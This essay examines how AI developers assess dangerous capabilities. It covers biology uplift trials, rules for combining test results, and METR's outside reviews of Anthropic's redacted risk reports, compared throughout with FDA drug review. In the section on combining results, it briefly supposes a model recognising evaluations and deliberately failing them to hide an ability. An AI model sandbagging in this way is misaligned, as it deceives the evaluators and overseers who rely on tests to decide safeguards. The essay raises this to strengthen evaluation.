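However, the null result is weak evidence too. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%). Detecting that reliably would take more than 500 people per group. And if two people in the internet group had finished instead of five, the language models would have appeared to nearly double the success rate.

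Whether the models pass depends on how much uplift a developer would have to rule out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial rules out a tripling but not a doubling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to run uplift trials, gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. By that standard, the models of mid-2025 pass, and about 45 people per group would have been enough. If the threshold were a doubling, the result would be inconclusive and safeguards would apply. Hong's team designed the trial to detect uplift, so its result did not depend on such a threshold. A developer that set one now, with the result already known, would in effect be choosing the conclusion.

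The trial does support the narrower claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 12% of such novices would complete the core tasks within eight weeks using those models. Real attackers might have longer, though they would also have to find their own laboratory and materials, which the trial provided. They might also use the models better. About 40% of participants with language models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

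The evidence was also soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still at work, and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, the models in the trial were more than a year old. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. That would be much faster, but it would take many trials to establish how benchmark scores relate to uplift. In Hong's trial, models with strong benchmark scores gave novices little measurable help.

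### The same question on a computer

Another recent trial had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without language models on biology questions and programming tasks. With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, and the average score on one virology test rose from 5% to 28%. The paper describes novices with language models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

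The two trials do not necessarily contradict each other, because a language model may help a novice choose the right answer without helping them carry out the work by hand. A drug regulator would recognise this as a surrogate that improved while the clinical outcome did not. Hong's trial deserves more weight on whether novices could finish the laboratory work, because it measured that work directly. But it had too few successes to cancel out the computer-based result. The computer-based trial is the more direct evidence when the danger lies mainly in planning or programming. A developer that runs both kinds of trial should decide beforehand which is primary.

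### What each combination supports

Suppose the developer in the yeast plan also asks experts to seek harmful help from the model and runs a small uplift trial. The table gives the verdict that each combination of results supports.

| Yeast test | Other evidence | Verdict | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out met | The experts got no useful help | Below the threshold | Retest when the verdict expires |
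| Rule-out met | The model guided a beginner through harder work | Treat as above the threshold | Find out what the test missed |
| Neither met | The experts got no useful help | Inconclusive, so safeguards apply | Repeat the test once, as planned |
| Neither met | The uplift trial leans towards uplift | Inconclusive, so safeguards apply | Run a larger trial before considering clearance |
| Rule-in met | The uplift trial finds clear uplift | Above the threshold | Test the safeguards |
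| Rule-in met | The uplift trial finds no clear uplift | Above the threshold | Check the trial's power and the test's validity |

In the second row, a single demonstration outweighs a low average score, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. In the last row, the trial's null result might mean that the yeast test is a poor proxy or that the trial was too small. The developer should therefore keep the safeguards until it knows which.

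Agreement between tests is reassuring only if the tests do not share a weakness, as with supporting data for a drug. Five low scores are little better evidence than one if the model could recognise all five tests and chose to fail them.

### Overruling a criterion only towards caution

In the table, other evidence can overturn a favourable result on the main test but not an unfavourable one. A developer could adopt this as a general rule, so that reviewers could treat a model as dangerous even though it met the rule-out criterion, but could never clear one that did not meet it. The rule is appealing because a developer would gain nothing by searching for reassuring results after a failure. It also fits the view of Vaccaro and colleagues that failing to detect a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

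But false alarms can become very common. Suppose developers test 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. As in the yeast plan, the criterion wrongly clears 5% of dangerous models and correctly clears 96% of harmless ones. Reviewers then examine ten other measures, each of which gives a warning for 30% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The table gives average numbers of models, assuming that all the measures are independent.

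| Warnings needed to overrule the criterion | Dangerous models cleared | Additional dangerous models caught | Additional false alarms | False alarms per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overruling | 0.50 | None | None | None |
| One | 0.01 | 0.49 | 35 | About 70 |
| Two | 0.07 | 0.43 | 7 | About 18 |

Requiring safeguards after a single warning makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is at least 70 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. That could well be true of a model that might help cause a pandemic, but probably not of one that might help with minor fraud. Requiring two warnings catches nearly as many dangerous models with a fifth of the false alarms, so reviewers should decide in advance how much contrary evidence they need.

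The rule also gives developers a reason not to look for danger. Once a model has met the criterion, further tests can only count against it, and a developer that runs none will never have to overrule a favourable result. The plan should therefore list the other tests as well as the primary one, and outsiders should be free to run their own.

The FDA can refuse a drug that met its primary endpoint and approve one that missed it. If it could not approve drugs that missed, patients with heart failure would have had to wait for a later trial to get carvedilol. The same freedom let the FDA approve aducanumab and Elevidys, so it does not always help patients.

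The argument for overruling in both directions is weaker for AI. Refusing a drug keeps it from almost everyone, whereas a developer can often add stronger safeguards to a model it considers dangerous and release it, as OpenAI did with Astra. A drug company may need years for another trial, but a developer can repeat many capability tests within weeks. If a model fails because the test was faulty, the developer can correct the test and run it again instead of arguing that the failure should not count. Repeating the test is less practical for an uplift trial that takes months. A one-way rule would then have serious drawbacks, and developers should reserve it for the most severe dangers.

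### Who gets to see the evidence

Even a careful rule for combining results leaves some questions to judgment, such as whether a demonstration was convincing. FDA reviewers, who work for the government, can see every patient's record when they make such judgments. If senior officials overrule them and approve a new drug, the agency's published reviews usually show it, as they did for Elevidys.

Anthropic has written some similar protections into its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wants outside experts to review the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Reviewers receive the whole report with only legally necessary redactions, or divide its sections among themselves, and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may criticise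 the company, and must judge whether its public redactions are reasonable and whether any affect a disagreement.

However, Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report covers a model past its AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The company decides whether the model has passed the threshold. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and separate trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to require a review. The trust can also request a review at other times and must approve the choice of reviewers.

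Reviewers have no automatic right to the data behind a report, and Anthropic promises only "some time" for their follow-up questions. They normally receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, can delay an approval by asking for more data.

At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Employees' criticisms of a report go to the board and the trust. This gives the company's overseers useful information, but the public gets no record of dissent like the FDA's.

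### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026 with different levels of access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used a model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and considered its results weak evidence about the overall risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR adds that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had seen only some of this evidence, which Anthropic had shared through other joint work.

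In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of the August report, using only an internal copy, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They disclosed these terms, which matters because a company with a veto could publish favourable reviews and suppress the others, much as drug companies used to leave failed trials unpublished.

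METR had far more access for the work it published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of AI models, mainly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

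Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Because the result varies so much with the analysis, outside reviewers have as much reason as drug sponsors to choose their main analysis in advance.

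Access to unreleased models changed what the evidence suggested. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they have to take METR's word, but they can't tell from these disclosures whether METR is right.

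Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Safety is a legitimate reason to withhold it, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring dangerous models sooner. But the information is also commercially valuable, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions.

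The redactions also make it harder to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold, which requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and said some days later that it had met it.

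METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low. But it said the August report had understated the acceleration, and thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold at that time.

In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

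With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. If Anthropic had needed to rule out a doubling, its whole plausible range would have had to lie below 2. Instead, the public version gave only which side of 2 the best estimate fell on. Readers could not have known how close it was until METR, which had the private version, told them in November.

| | FDA drug review | Anthropic's policy on outside review | METR's November assessment |
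|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | All study reports and patient records, plus inspections | The risk report, with few redactions, and some answers to questions | Extensive internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models |
| Limits on publication | The FDA must publish its reviews of new drugs it approves | Reviewers may publish their views but not confidential information | Anthropic could redact non-public information but METR could say so |
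| Who makes the decision | FDA officials | Anthropic | Anthropic |

METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. These arrangements do not show bias, and METR's reviews of Anthropic were not uniformly favourable. But METR depends on companies to give it access again, while a drug company that wants approval has to go through the FDA.

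### What a government institute could do

A government institute would find some of these problems easier, because it can keep commercial secrets and does not compete with the companies it examines. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run a secure registry for uplift trials. Researchers would submit their plans, independent experts would check the methods before data collection, and approved auditors could see the details without making them public. If such an institute also had Anthropic's full evidence, it could tell the public whether the redactions concealed anything that would change METR's conclusions.

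An institute that relies on voluntary access can still be turned away. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, but a subpoena would give lawmakers the evidence without necessarily making it public. A government body can also come under political pressure, and it may need the same small group of experts. For example, METR works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of Hong's trial and helped write the audit of system cards in 2025. An institute should therefore publish its own reviewers' disagreements and let other evaluators challenge its conclusions.

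### A checklist for reading a verdict

Readers of a system card or risk report seldom have access to the underlying data, but they can check how the developer reached its verdict. They should be stricter when the developer clears a model than when it adds safeguards as a precaution. If a clearance has no dated plan or leaves out contrary results, they should treat the danger as not yet ruled out, however good the scores look.

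| What to check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan dated? | The developer lodged its criteria with an outside body before testing | The criteria first appear alongside the scores |
| Did the developer declare its deviations? | Each change has a date, a reason and a note on who had seen results | The plan and the report differ without explanation |
| Does the report show contrary results? | Hong's team reported the null result and the signs of uplift together | The public version sounds more certain than the private one |
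| Did anyone justify overruling a criterion? | The reasons rest on evidence that does not share the main test's weaknesses | Officials use an argument that their advisers never considered |
| Did the developer record dissent? | The report names the disputed point and explains how the decision-makers settled it | The company describes a "holistic assessment" with no disagreements |
| Is there a follow-up? | A named test has a deadline and a result that would reverse the verdict | The developer promises to keep monitoring the situation |
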